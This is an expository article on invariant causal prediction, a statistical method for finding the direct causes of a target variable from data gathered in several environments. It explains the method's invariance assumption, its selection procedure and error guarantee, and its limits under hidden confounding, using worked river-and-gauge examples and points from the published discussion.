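# Invariant causal prediction: assumptions, selection procedure and limits under unobserved confounding

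## Causal models, interventions and environments

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is a statistical method that uses data from several different settings to find the direct causes of a target variable among a list of candidates. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen circulated it as a preprint, *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), and published it a year later in the Journal of the Royal Statistical Society as *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016). A variable's relation to its direct causes tends to stay the same when other parts of the system change, while many other correlations do not. ICP therefore searches for sets of predictors whose relation to the target is the same in every setting. Peters and colleagues intended it for problems where causes cannot be identified from observational data alone and a randomised experiment is not feasible.

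"Causal inference by using invariant prediction: identification and confidence intervals" opens with the question of how predictions from causal and non-causal models differ. The difference may not appear until someone intervenes on the system. Under an intervention, the causal model will in general predict as well as before, while the non-causal model can go badly wrong.

Take a river. Let Y be the height of the water, X₁ the rain that fell upstream and X₂ the reading of an electronic gauge, each measured as a deviation from its average in convenient units. Rain raises the river, and the river moves the gauge:

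Y = X₁ + ε  
X₂ = Y + δ

Here ε and δ are random noise, independent of the rain and of each other. Suppose that the rain and ε each have variance 1 and that δ has variance 0.5. The best linear prediction of the river's height is X₁ using the rain and 0.8X₂ using the gauge. The table gives the average squared error of these two fixed rules in the original setting and after two different changes.

| Setting | Error of the rain rule (X₁) | Error of the gauge rule (0.8 X₂) | Best slope on the gauge |
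|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Gauge damaged, its noise four times as large | 1 | 5.2 | 0.20 |
| Rainfall twice as variable | 1 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

In the original setting, the gauge predicts the target much better than rain does, so choosing predictors by accuracy would mean choosing an effect of the target over its cause. Damage to the gauge then ruins the gauge rule. More variable rain does less harm, but it also changes that rule's best slope, even though nobody touched the gauge. The rain rule keeps the same slope and error throughout. We can tell which rule will last only by comparing the rows.

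### Structural equation models and their graphs

The two river equations belong to a structural equation model (SEM), a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise stands for whatever the model leaves out. Most of the theory in the 2016 paper concerns linear models, in which the equation for a variable Xⱼ reads

Xⱼ = Σₖ βⱼₖ Xₖ + εⱼ

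with a coefficient βⱼₖ for the direct effect of Xₖ on Xⱼ, and with independent, normally distributed noise terms εⱼ.

Y = X₁ + ε can be rearranged algebraically into X₁ = Y − ε, but the result is not a valid structural equation, because raising the river does not make it rain. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a review of the main causal frameworks, use this asymmetry to distinguish structural equations from ordinary regression. A regression describes the data as they arose, while a structural model also determines what would happen if someone removed or replaced any of its equations.

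Every such model has a directed graph, with one node per variable and an arrow from Xₖ to Xⱼ whenever Xₖ appears on the right-hand side of the equation for Xⱼ. The river's graph is rain → river → gauge. The parents of a variable are its direct causes, the nodes with arrows straight into it. Its ancestors are all its causes, direct or indirect, from which a path of forward arrows leads to it, and its descendants are the variables that such paths reach from it. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. If the river model also included soil moisture, and rain acted on the river only through it, rain would still be an ancestor of the river but no longer a parent. The standard theory assumes that the graph is acyclic, so no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. ICP allows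 some feedback among the predictors, but none that runs through the target.

### Interventions and environments

An intervention is an outside change to the equation or noise of one or more variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill, where the gas knob controls the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match overrides the equation for the flame, which changes how the meat cooks but doesn't move the gas knob. Observing a low flame without intervening, however, is evidence about the knob's position.

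Peters and colleagues work with three kinds of intervention on a variable Xⱼ:

- A do-intervention sets the variable to a value aⱼ. It replaces the whole equation with Xⱼ = aⱼ and so cuts every arrow into Xⱼ. A gauge that has jammed at one reading is an example.
- A noise-scaling intervention multiplies the noise by a factor, so that Aⱼεⱼ takes the place of εⱼ. The coefficients and the arrows stay. The damaged gauge in the table is a case with Aⱼ = 4.
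- A noise-shift intervention adds a term, so that εⱼ + Cⱼ takes the place of εⱼ. A technician who remounts the gauge too high shifts all its readings in this way.

The factor Aⱼ and the shift Cⱼ may be constants or random variables. Statisticians call the second and third kinds of intervention "soft" because the variable still responds to its causes. Soft interventions are often more realistic. In gene-knockout experiments, for instance, an intervention aimed at one gene can disturb others, so Peters and colleagues also treat the case in which the noise of every predictor changes at once.

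An environment is a setting or group of observations in which the predictors may have a different distribution than in other environments. One environment might contain observations made without intervention, and another those made under some intervention. Environments can also arise without deliberate experiments. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the examples of data from ten countries and economic data divided into blocks of consecutive time points. The analyst has to know which environment each observation came from, but not what made the environments differ. The one restriction is that an environment may affect the target only through the target's causes.

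### Reading independence from a graph

Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given a set of variables S if learning B adds no information about A once the values in S are known. In symbols, this means P(A | B, S) = P(A | S). We can read many such independencies from the graph of a structural model without calculation, using a rule called d-separation.

A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables without visiting a node twice, whichever way the arrows point. In a chain A → M → B or a fork A ← M → B, M transmits dependence between A and B, and conditioning on M blocks the path. For example, once the height of the river is known, rainfall provides no further information about the gauge. A common effect A → M ← B, called a collider, blocks the path unless we condition on M or one of its descendants. A set S d-separates A from B if it blocks every path between them.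 If the noise terms are independent, A and B are then independent given S.

The least intuitive part of the rule is that conditioning on a common effect can make its causes dependent. In the grill example, suppose the gas level and the igniter are independent. A cook who sees no flame and knows that someone pressed the igniter can conclude that the gas is off. The two causes are therefore dependent among the occasions without a flame, although they are independent overall. The rule extends to descendants of the common effect, such as raw meat, because they also provide evidence about the flame, though weaker evidence.

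The same rule explains the table of river predictions. In an appendix, Peters and colleagues draw the environment as an extra node E, with an arrow to every variable that an intervention acts on. For the damaged gauge, the graph contains E → gauge ← river. The environment and the river are independent, but regressing the river on the gauge conditions on the gauge and makes them dependent, so the slope changes with the environment. For the altered rainfall, the path is E → rain → river. Conditioning on the rain blocks this path, but conditioning on the gauge does not. Checking whether a relation is stable across environments therefore means checking whether its predictors block every path from E to Y in the graph.

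Data from a single environment are much less informative. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all imply that X and Z are dependent, but independent given Y. Independence tests on observational data therefore cannot distinguish these graphs, and methods that rely only on such tests can at best return the whole class of graphs consistent with the results.

### Hidden confounders and faithfulness

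Hidden confounders are a recurring complication in the literature on ICP. A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable that affects both the target and at least one of its observed causes. Air temperature could be one for the river, if it influences both rainfall and snowmelt. With temperature missing from the data, the noise in the river's equation is no longer independent of the rain, and the regression of river on rain mixes the effect of rain with that of melting snow. The main results of the 2016 paper assume no hidden confounders. An unobserved variable that affects the target but is unrelated to its observed causes can be treated as part of the target's noise, as long as its distribution is the same in every environment.

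The other complication is that d-separation guarantees independence, but its absence does not guarantee dependence. Effects can cancel. Peters and colleagues give an example with two predictors:

Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise  
X₃ = −X₂ + noise

Raising X₂ by one unit raises Y by one unit directly and lowers it by one unit through X₃, so X₂ is independent of Y even though it is a parent of Y. Faithfulness is the assumption that every conditional independence in the data follows from the graph, and none from effects that happen to cancel. Exact cancellation requires finely tuned coefficients, which in linear models form a set of measure zero. But Wang and colleagues note that distributions close to violating faithfulness can make up a substantial share of the possibilities, and in a finite sample a near-cancellation is hard to distinguish from an exact one. ICP's protection against false discoveries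 does not depend on faithfulness, unlike that of many methods that search for a causal graph.

### Stable mechanisms before 2016

The idea that causal relations remain stable when conditions change is much older than ICP. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo called this property "autonomy", a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch. He used the example of a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road can establish an accurate relation between pressure on the throttle and top speed, but that relation may break down if any working part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. Haavelmo considered a relation more autonomous the wider the range of changes it would survive.

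A year earlier, Haavelmo had worked out what this implies for policy. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2014) recounts how Haavelmo represented a government that holds national income at a fixed level. He modified the one equation that determined income and left the others intact. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold replaced this modification with "wiping out" the equation altogether, and Pearl later built his do-operator on the same step. Pearl calls the underlying assumption "modularity", meaning that an intervention replaces the equations it targets and leaves all the others unchanged.

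Real systems may not be modular. Wang and colleagues mention a medical treatment that changes how patients behave or report their symptoms, so that the equation for the outcome no longer holds. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) treats modularity as an approximation that leaves out interactions too complex to know or control. A related objection is that economic policies alter the equations economists use to predict their effects. Pearl replies that such side effects belong in the description of the intervention. This helps most when the analyst knows what the intervention was, and a user of ICP often does not. However, ICP needs only part of modularity. The predictors' equations, and even the arrows among them, may change between environments, provided that the target's own equation holds. The medical example would still be a problem because the treatment changes the target's equation.

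### What was new in 2016

Haavelmo and his successors reasoned from causes to stability, arguing that a variable's relation to its causes will not change. Bühlmann credits the 2016 paper with taking up the reverse inference, from observed stability to causes. He suggests that earlier researchers may have neglected it because stability was hard to check without the large data sets of recent decades. The reverse inference is riskier, because a set of predictors can be stable without being the set of causes.

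Peters and colleagues gave ICP an error guarantee. ICP applies a statistical test to each set of predictors and draws its conclusion from all the sets that the test does not reject. A test at level α rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, often 0.05. It may also fail to reject a false hypothesis if the sample is too small or the departure from the hypothesis is too slight to detect. If the assumptions hold, the variables that ICP reports are all direct causes of the target with probability at least 1 − α. Comparable guarantees had been hard to obtain for methods that first search for a graph and then estimate effects from it, because the search distorts the usual confidence intervals.

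ICP also does not require knowledge of which variables the interventions acted on or what kind of interventions they were. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl had handled interventions with unknown targets in 2001, as had Daniel Eaton and Kevin Murphy in 2007. Peters and colleagues added the guarantee and a procedure that concentrates on one target variable, without having to fit a model of the whole system. The method is designed to leave out a variable when the environments differ too little to show whether it is a cause.

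## The invariance assumption

ICP rests on a single assumption about how the target depends on some of the predictors. Peters and colleagues state it for linear models and call it Assumption 1. It says that there is a vector of coefficients γ* such that, in every environment e,

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ* + εᵉ

Here Yᵉ and Xᵉ are the target and the predictors as they occur in environment e, μ is a constant, and εᵉ is noise with mean zero and finite variance. S* is the set of predictors whose coefficients in γ* are not zero. The assumption makes these demands:

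- The coefficients γ* and the constant μ are the same in every environment.
- The noise has the same distribution in every environment. Nobody needs to know what that distribution is.
- Within each environment, the noise is independent of the predictors in S*.

In the river example, S* contains only the rain, with a coefficient of 1. The gauge can't replace the rain because the gauge's slope changes between environments.

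Invariance requires the noise distribution, as well as the slopes, to be the same across environments. Peters and colleagues give an example from yeast, where biologists measured gene activity in normal cells and in strains with one gene deleted. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the deletion strains, although YMR321C itself was not deleted in any of them. A model with no predictors therefore fails this requirement, because all the variation in YMR321C's activity counts as noise, and its spread differs between the two groups. Once the model includes the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the remaining difference between the groups is no longer significant.

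The predictors, by contrast, may have any distribution in any environment, and even the arrows among them may change. In the published discussion of the paper, Peter Thwaites raised a case based on Judea Pearl's garden sprinkler example. The season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, and these two determine whether the ground is wet. Suppose someone adopts the rule "in summer, turn the sprinkler on; otherwise, turn it off if it rains". This adds an arrow from rain to sprinkler. If wet ground is the target, the assumption still holds, because rain and the sprinkler wet the ground exactly as before.

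Assumption 1 fails if the target's own equation changes between environments. *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (2024) describes a search for the causes of a disease, with countries as environments. The same diet and genes lead to a bad outcome more often where health care is poor, so the coefficients differ between countries. Unlike ICP, the method in that paper lets the coefficients vary.

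### The same assumption as a conditional independence

The general form of the assumption does not require the relationship to be linear. It requires that Yᵉ = g(Xᵉ, εᵉ) for some function g that is the same in every environment. The function uses only the predictors in S*, and the noise meets the same conditions as before. Peters and colleagues show that this is equivalent to requiring that the distribution of the target given the predictors in S* be the same in every environment.

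If neither g nor the noise distribution changes, the target's distribution given the predictors can't change either. Conversely, suppose that these conditional distributions agree. We can then draw a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and let g return the corresponding quantile of the target's distribution given the predictors, so that a draw of 0.5 returns the median. The random number serves as the noise and is independent of the predictors by construction. In the general form, assuming independent noise therefore adds no separate restriction on the observed data.

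The linear form requires that the spread of the noise not depend on the predictors in S*, even if that dependence is the same in every environment. Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton objected to this in the discussion, arguing that in many applications it might be enough for the average of Y given the predictors to stay the same. The general form allows the spread to vary with the predictors, but it still requires more than a stable average.

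If we write E for a variable that labels the environment, X_S* for the predictors in S* and ⊥ for "is independent of", the general form becomes

Y ⊥ E | X_S*

This is the condition that d-separation lets us check on a graph with an environment node.

The comparison only works where the environments' predictor values overlap. If one region has only light rain and another only heavy rain, comparing them requires a further assumption, such as linearity. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, stresses that strong interventions can cause this problem by pushing the predictors into ranges that the other environments never reach.

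### Why the direct causes satisfy it

Assumption 1 does not mention causes. Peters and colleagues kept the word out deliberately, so that the assumption would be purely mathematical. The link to causality is their Proposition 1. It concerns a linear structural equation model with an acyclic graph and two conditions:

- Every environment arises from interventions on variables other than Y. They may be do-interventions or soft ones.
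- In every environment, the noise in Y's equation is independent of the noise in the equations of Y's ancestors.

The proposition then says that the parents of Y, with their structural coefficients, satisfy Assumption 1.

The proof starts from the structural equation for Y, which is a weighted sum of Y's parents plus its own noise. Nobody intervenes on Y, so the weights and the noise distribution are the same in every environment. The noise is also independent of the parents. Because the graph is acyclic, the parents' values depend only on the noise of Y's ancestors and the values the interventions introduce, and Y's noise is independent of all of these.

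The last step is where the absence of hidden confounders enters. Take the river again, with air temperature T as the hidden confounder:

X₁ = T + η  
Y = X₁ + T + ε

Let T, η and ε be independent, each with variance 1. If T is unobserved, the noise in the river's equation is T + ε, which is correlated with the rain, so regressing the river on the rain gives a slope of 1.5 instead of 1. If the standard deviation of η doubles in a second environment, the slope drops to 1.2, although the river's equation is unchanged. The rain is still a cause with a constant effect, but the set containing only the rain is no longer invariant.

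The coefficient of 1 and the distribution of T + ε are the same in both environments, so only the independence fails. In *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) call invariance without the independence requirement "weak invariance". Weak invariance still holds under hidden confounding, but it can't be checked with ordinary regression, which does not recover the right coefficients.

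Other unobserved variables do less harm. Rain acts on the river through soil moisture, and if nobody measures soil moisture, rain takes its place as a parent of the river. Borriero and colleagues prove that invariance holds here as long as no environment intervenes on the unobserved link. A drainage scheme that changed how the soil holds water would break invariance. An unobserved common cause of the river and the gauge is also harmless, because Proposition 1 only restricts the noise of Y's ancestors, and the gauge is not one of them.

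The proof hardly uses the equations for variables other than Y, so Bühlmann states the result with only the structural equation for Y and leaves the distribution of the predictors unspecified.

### What can serve as an environment

Peters and colleagues list several kinds of data that can form an environment: observations without intervention, a known intervention on a known variable, a random intervention at an unknown place, and observations made under changed circumstances. The analyst does not need to know which variables an intervention hit, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) also points out, but must know that it did not hit the target. This is easy with gene deletions, because the laboratory knows which gene it removed and can exclude strains missing the target gene.

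The invariance assumption is harder to justify when the environments are places or periods. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, require that the environment variable E be neither a parent nor a descendant of Y. If there are also no hidden variables, Y ⊥ E | X_S* follows from the local Markov condition, a standard property of structural equation models under which a variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents.

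An example from Heinze-Deml and colleagues shows how hard this condition can be to meet. The target is a country's fertility rate, the environments are continents, and the nine predictors include infant mortality, income per head and the share of people living in cities. A country's fertility does not determine its continent, so E is not a descendant of the target. But E must not be a parent either, which means the continent may influence fertility only through the nine predictors. If ideas about family size spread within continents and affect fertility directly, the condition fails, because no predictor measures those ideas. The researchers call their choice of variables and environments debatable and use the data mainly to illustrate the method.

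The condition resembles the one economists impose on an instrumental variable, which may affect the outcome only through the treatment. An instrument must also affect the treatment, whereas an environment need not affect anything. If the environment has no effect, the data look the same in every environment and ICP finds no causes.

### Splitting one data set

An analyst with only observational data can create environments by dividing the observations into groups. Peters and colleagues allow the split to use any variable U that Y does not affect, directly or indirectly, or any function of U, such as whether it lies above its median. The distribution of Y given its parents is then the same in every group, by the local Markov condition. In their application, they split American school pupils by distance to the nearest college. U may be one of the causes of Y, although they expect the method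 to detect more when it is not.

Splitting the data by the value of the target breaks the assumption. In the original river data, the noise ε averages zero at every level of rain. If we split the data into days when the water is above its average height and days when it is below, ε averages about +0.56 on the high-water days, because a positive ε raises the water, and about −0.56 on the low-water days. The regression of river on rain has a slope of about 0.53 in both groups, but the constants are +0.83 and −0.83, so the true cause no longer looks invariant.

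Splitting on an effect of the target is worse. Suppose we divide the days by whether the gauge reads above or below its average. Rain alone fails again for the same reason, and the empty set also fails. The gauge alone passes, because its exact reading determines the group, so the group adds no information about the river once we know the reading. The regression of river on gauge has a slope of 0.8 and the same noise in both groups. Gauge and rain together also pass. ICP reports the variables common to all the sets that pass, so with enough data it would report the gauge as a cause of the river.

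If U precedes Y, it can't be an effect of Y, but the two may still have a hidden common cause. Thomas Richardson and James Robins argued in the discussion that when an experimenter assigns units to environments, it is plausible that nothing else influences the assignment, but that this is often implausible when an analyst forms the groups afterwards. Peters and colleagues replied that the splitting variable may have causes of its own, provided that it is not a descendant of the target. This is correct if those causes are observed or unrelated to the target. If families who value education more tend to live near colleges, and the data don't record how much they value it, then distance to the nearest college carries information about the target that the observed causes do not.

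When no suitable variable is available, one can try to estimate the groups. Bühlmann suggests a clustering algorithm that uses only non-descendants of Y.

### What pooling costs

The reverse operation is to merge several environments into one. Peters and colleagues justify it by treating each environment as a mixture of more basic experimental settings, so merging environments produces another mixture. If the distribution of Y given S* is the same in every basic setting, it is the same in every mixture of them, so merging can't violate the invariance assumption.

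It can, however, remove the differences that ICP needs. If rainfall varies with the season, grouping daily records by season gives environments that differ. Grouping them by day of the week gives every group the same mixture of seasons, which is useless for ICP but does not produce false causes. In the extreme case, all the data are in one environment. If the variables are also jointly normal, regressing the target on any set of predictors leaves noise that is independent of those predictors, so every set satisfies the assumption.

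Larger groups, however, give each test more data. Peters and colleagues suggest either fixing the grouping in advance or trying several groupings and making the significance level stricter to compensate. Richardson and Robins objected that pooled observations no longer all come from the same distribution. Peters and colleagues replied that only the noise in the target's equation needs to be identically distributed, because the tests condition on the predictors.

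Splitting the data into more groups can help even when the data within a group are homogeneous. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, simulated a series with three regimes, the last much longer than the others. When they cut the series at the two true change points, their method identified a certain cause in roughly 20% of runs. Cutting the long regime into shorter pieces raised that rate considerably. Their test statistic sums the differences between blocks, and the extra cuts tripled the number of terms that compared the first regime with the last.

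### More than one set can satisfy the assumption

Assumption 1 requires a suitable set S* to exist, but not to be unique. In the river example, which sets are suitable depends on the available environments. The table lists every set of predictors and whether the distribution of the river's height, given that set, stays the same across environments.

| Set of predictors | Original and damaged gauge | Original and altered rainfall | All three environments |
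|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Rain | Same | Same | Same |
| Gauge | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Rain and gauge | Changes | Same | Changes |

Damage to the gauge does not affect the river, so even the empty set is invariant in the first comparison. In the second, the set of rain and gauge reading is also invariant, even though the gauge reading is an effect of the target. This is because the best prediction from both is one third of the rain plus two thirds of the gauge reading, however variable the rain is. Rain is the only invariant set when all three environments are compared together, but not in either comparison alone.

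With more variables, there is usually more than one invariant set. Patel proves that if invariance fails across the environments for every set that lacks a parent of Y and every set that contains a descendant of Y, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendants. Adding an irrelevant variable, such as the price of bread, to the parents therefore gives another invariant set. Under these conditions, the smallest invariant set is unique and consists of the parents.

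The statisticians Philip Dawid and Vanessa Didelez pressed this point in the discussion. Dawid used an example from the paper with a target Y and four other variables, X₂ to X₅. The direct causes of Y are X₂ and X₄, and X₅ acts on Y through X₄. The example has three environments: one purely observational, one with interventions on X₂ and X₃, and one with an intervention on X₄. Dawid asked what we could conclude from the first two environments alone.

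Neither environment includes an intervention on X₄, so X₅ predicts X₄ equally well in both. Suppose that X₄ = X₅ + noise and Y = X₂ + X₄ + noise. Substituting gives Y = X₂ + X₅ + noise, with the two noise terms combined, and this equation also holds in both environments. The sets {X₂, X₄} and {X₂, X₅} both satisfy Assumption 1, and neither contains the other, so there is no unique smallest set. The third environment would distinguish them, because the intervention on X₄ removes its dependence on X₅ and so changes the relation between Y and {X₂, X₅}. Without data from that environment, we can't tell which of the two sets would remain invariant under the intervention.

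Didelez concluded that the phrase "the true causal predictors" was unjustified, because the paper defined S* relative to whatever experiments were available. Dawid went further and argued that, without strong additional assumptions, we cannot expect any invariance found in the first two environments to persist in a new one. He asked what those assumptions should be and how anyone might justify them.

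In their reply, Peters and colleagues conceded that their exposition had been confusing and restated the theorem. They distinguish the set 𝓔 of observed environments from a larger set 𝓕, which contains 𝓔 and all other environments of interest. In Bühlmann's example of data from ten countries, 𝓕 could include every country in the world. S* is now a set that satisfies Assumption 1 across all of 𝓕. Under the restated theorem, for every such 𝓕 and S*, the variables that ICP reports from 𝓔 alone all belong to S* with probability at least 1 − α. This holds because a set that is invariant across 𝓕 is also invariant across 𝓔.

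In Dawid's example, if 𝓕 consists of all three environments, the only candidate for S* is {X₂, X₄}. For other choices of 𝓕, S* could be {X₂, X₅} or {X₂, X₄, X₅}. The guarantee holds for each of these because ICP, given only the first two environments, would report at most X₂, which belongs to all three sets, and would not distinguish between X₄ and X₅. In a structural equation model, 𝓕 can include every possible intervention except those on Y, and by Proposition 1 the parents of Y are then always a valid S*.

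The reply settles the question of definition but leaves Dawid's question about justification open, because the theorem assumes that some set of predictors is invariant across 𝓕, most of which is unobserved. Data can count against this assumption, for instance when every set of predictors fails the invariance test in the observed environments 𝓔, but no test on 𝓔 can establish that an invariance extends to the rest of 𝓕.

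### Doing without structural equations

Didelez also argued that the method requires weaker assumptions than the paper suggests. Many researchers find structural equation models too strong, mainly because they imply a joint distribution of the outcomes the same unit would have had under different treatments. Nobody can observe these outcomes together, since each unit receives only one treatment. She proposed using the decision-theoretic framework from Dawid (2014), *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, instead. This framework describes causal questions as relations between "regimes" under which one could gather data, such as passive observation and various interventions.

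In this framework the environment label is a regime indicator σ, and Assumption 1 becomes Y ⊥ σ | X_S*. The formula looks the same as before, but someone chooses the regime, so σ is not a random variable and ordinary conditional independence does not apply to it. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (Constantinou and Dawid, 2015) extends the concept to cover such variables.

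The change also affects the target of the search. Didelez would start from a decision about which of the variables we can manipulate are most effective in steering Y. An ideal experiment that randomised all of them would give the answer, so the analyst has to ask whether the actual data can stand in for that experiment. An unobserved variable does not necessarily violate any assumption. In one of her examples, ignoring such a variable means that S* must include an indirect cause of Y, but she still considers the resulting set a meaningful target. In another, the relation is invariant only given the extra variable, so the analyst has to measure it.

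Peters and colleagues largely agreed. They replied that neither Assumption 1 nor the theorem refers to structural equations, and that they had used these models only as an example and never for statements about what would have happened to an individual unit. In an appendix to their paper, they derive the same invariance from potential outcomes, the other main language of causal inference. The structural model is needed only to call the members of S* the direct causes of Y.

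## How the procedure selects a set of causes

Because several sets of predictors can be invariant at once, ICP reports only the variables that all of them have in common. For p predictors and a significance level α, Peters and colleagues set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Test each of the 2ᵖ sets of predictors, including the empty set, for invariance at level α. The sets that the test does not reject are the accepted sets.
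2. Report the variables that belong to every accepted set.
3. For each accepted set, compute a confidence region for the coefficients in the regression of the target on that set, with all other coefficients equal to zero. The union of these regions is the confidence region for the causal coefficients.

In symbols, the reported set is Ŝ = ⋂ S, where the intersection runs over the accepted sets S.

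Assumption 1 requires that some vector of coefficients work in every environment. For a set S, the only candidate is the vector from regressing Y on the predictors in S, because least squares recovers the coefficients when the noise is independent of those predictors. S is therefore invariant exactly when this regression has the same coefficients in every environment and its residuals are independent of the predictors in S, with the same distribution in every environment.

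### A worked example

Take two predictors and the equations

Y = X₁ + ε  
X₂ = Y + δ

This example uses the earlier graph of the rain, the river and the gauge, with rounder numbers. All variables are normal with mean zero. In environment 1, X₁, ε and δ each have variance 1. In environment 2, X₁ has variance 4 and nothing else has changed. With two predictors there are four sets to test, and the table shows what each regression would give with unlimited data.

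| Set | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | No |
| X₁ | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | Slope 2/3, residual variance 2/3 | Slope 5/6, residual variance 5/6 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | Yes |

The last row holds because X₁ and X₂ each differ from Y by an independent error of variance 1, so the best prediction of Y from both is their average, however much X₁ varies.

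The accepted sets are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, so ICP correctly returns their intersection, {X₁}. It leaves out X₂, even though X₂ improves the prediction, because the accepted set {X₁} does not contain it.

For the third step, we write the coefficients of X₁ and X₂ as a pair. With unlimited data, the set {X₁} gives (1, 0) and {X₁, X₂} gives (1/2, 1/2), so the union consists of these two points. Summarised one variable at a time, the union gives a range of 1/2 to 1 for the coefficient of X₁ and 0 to 1/2 for that of X₂. The range for X₁ excludes zero, which is consistent with the reported set. The true values, 1 and 0, are at the ends of the two ranges. More data from the same two environments would not narrow the ranges, because both sets are invariant across them.

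Now suppose that the second environment changes only the noise of X₂, raising the variance of δ from 1 to 4. The distribution of Y is the same in both environments, so the empty set passes. {X₁} passes too. {X₂} fails because its slope falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and {X₁, X₂} fails because its slopes change from 1/2 each to 4/5 for X₁ and 1/5 for X₂. The accepted sets, the empty set and {X₁}, have no variable in common, so ICP reports no causes.

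The procedure reports no causes whenever it accepts the empty set. If the target's distribution is the same in every environment, the environments give no reason to think that any predictor influences it. In this case, the data rule out X₂ as a cause, since no accepted set includes it, but leave X₁ open. The reported set does not show this difference. The coefficient region does reflect the exclusion of X₂, because the coefficient of X₂ is zero in both accepted sets.

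Across all three environments, only {X₁} is invariant, as in the river example, and with unlimited data its coefficient is exactly 1. Peters and colleagues call the variables common to all invariant sets the "identifiable causal predictors". With unlimited data, ICP can report no variables beyond these. As long as Assumption 1 holds, adding environments can enlarge this set but cannot shrink it.

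### The coverage guarantee

Let S* be a set of predictors that satisfies Assumption 1, such as the parents of Y in a structural equation model without hidden confounders or interventions on the target. Suppose also that the test is valid, so that it rejects an invariant set with probability at most α. The theorem of Peters and colleagues then says that

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

so that, with probability at least 1 − α, ICP reports no variable outside S*. The proof is short:

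1. S* is invariant, so the test rejects it with probability at most α.
2. If the test does not reject S*, then S* is one of the accepted sets.
3. Any variable that belongs to every accepted set then belongs to S*.
4. ICP can therefore report a false cause only if the test rejects S*, which happens with probability at most α.

ICP can reject S* and still avoid a false report. Suppose an unlucky sample makes the test reject {X₁} in the first version of the example. If {X₁, X₂} is then the only accepted set, ICP wrongly reports X₂ as a cause. But if the test also accepts the empty set, ICP reports nothing and makes no error. The true error rate is often below α for this reason.

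The guarantee applies to the procedure's performance over repeated samples, and a particular report can be less trustworthy than 1 − α suggests. For example, if none of the predictors causes the target, S* is empty. At α = 0.05, the guarantee then means that ICP will report variables in at most 5% of samples, but all of those reports will be wrong.

This matters when an analyst applies ICP to many targets and looks only at the findings. Peters and colleagues used each of 6,170 genes in the yeast data as the target in turn. To account for the number of genes, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests.

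### Why the number of sets does not matter

No such correction is needed for the number of sets. This is surprising at first. With 13 predictors there are 8,192 sets, and if all of them were invariant, tests at the 5% level would wrongly reject about 400. But the proof uses only one of these tests, the test of S*. The others can go wrong in two ways, and neither can produce a false cause as long as S* is accepted:

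- The test may accept a set that is not invariant. This adds a set to the intersection, which can only remove variables from the report.
- The test may reject an invariant set other than S*. This can add variables to the report, but only variables in S*, because S* still takes part in the intersection.

The analyst doesn't know which set is S*, so the test has to be valid for each set separately, but not for all of them at once.

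Li and Goeman (2024), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, put the same point in terms of p-values for single variables. Let p_S be the p-value from the invariance test of the set S. For the hypothesis that Xᵢ is not a cause, they define

pᵢ* = the largest p_S among all sets S that do not contain Xᵢ.

They prove that, except when the test rejects every set, ICP reports Xᵢ exactly when pᵢ* ≤ α. In the example, ICP reports X₁ if the test rejects both the empty set and {X₂}, the two sets without X₁.

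If Xᵢ is not a cause, S* is among the sets without Xᵢ, so pᵢ* is at least as large as the p-value of S*. Every false report therefore requires the same event, a p-value of α or less for S*, so the probabilities of false reports do not add up as they would in separate tests.

### Why faithfulness is not needed

Effects that cancel, which faithfulness would rule out, can make additional sets invariant, but additional sets can only shrink the intersection. Take the earlier example of cancellation, Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise with X₃ = −X₂ + noise, and let the noise terms of X₂ and X₃ have the same distribution. Peters and colleagues consider three environments: one observational, one with X₂ held at zero and one with X₃ held at zero. In each, Y is the sum of its own noise and the noise term of either X₂ or X₃, so its distribution stays the same and the empty set is invariant. ICP therefore misses both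 causes, although the experimenter intervened on both, but it does not report a false one.

In the published discussion, the computer scientist Joris Mooij called this a remarkable feature of the method. He compared it with a procedure that Gregory Cooper proposed in 1997, which infers that an observed variable is a direct or indirect cause of the target if the target depends on the environment but becomes independent of it given that variable. This inference needs faithfulness, because an accidental independence would lead to a false conclusion. ICP counts a variable as a cause only if every set without it fails, so it never infers causation from a single set passing. Mooij added that ICP instead requires other strong assumptions, in particular the absence of hidden confounders, which he also thought likely to fail in practice.

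### Confidence intervals for the coefficients

The confidence region for the coefficients has a weaker guarantee. It contains the true coefficient vector γ* with probability at least 1 − 2α. It can exclude γ* if the test rejects S*, which leaves the region for S* out of the union, or if the test accepts S* but the region for S* does not contain γ*. Each event has probability at most α, so the probability that either occurs is at most 2α. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage is 90%.

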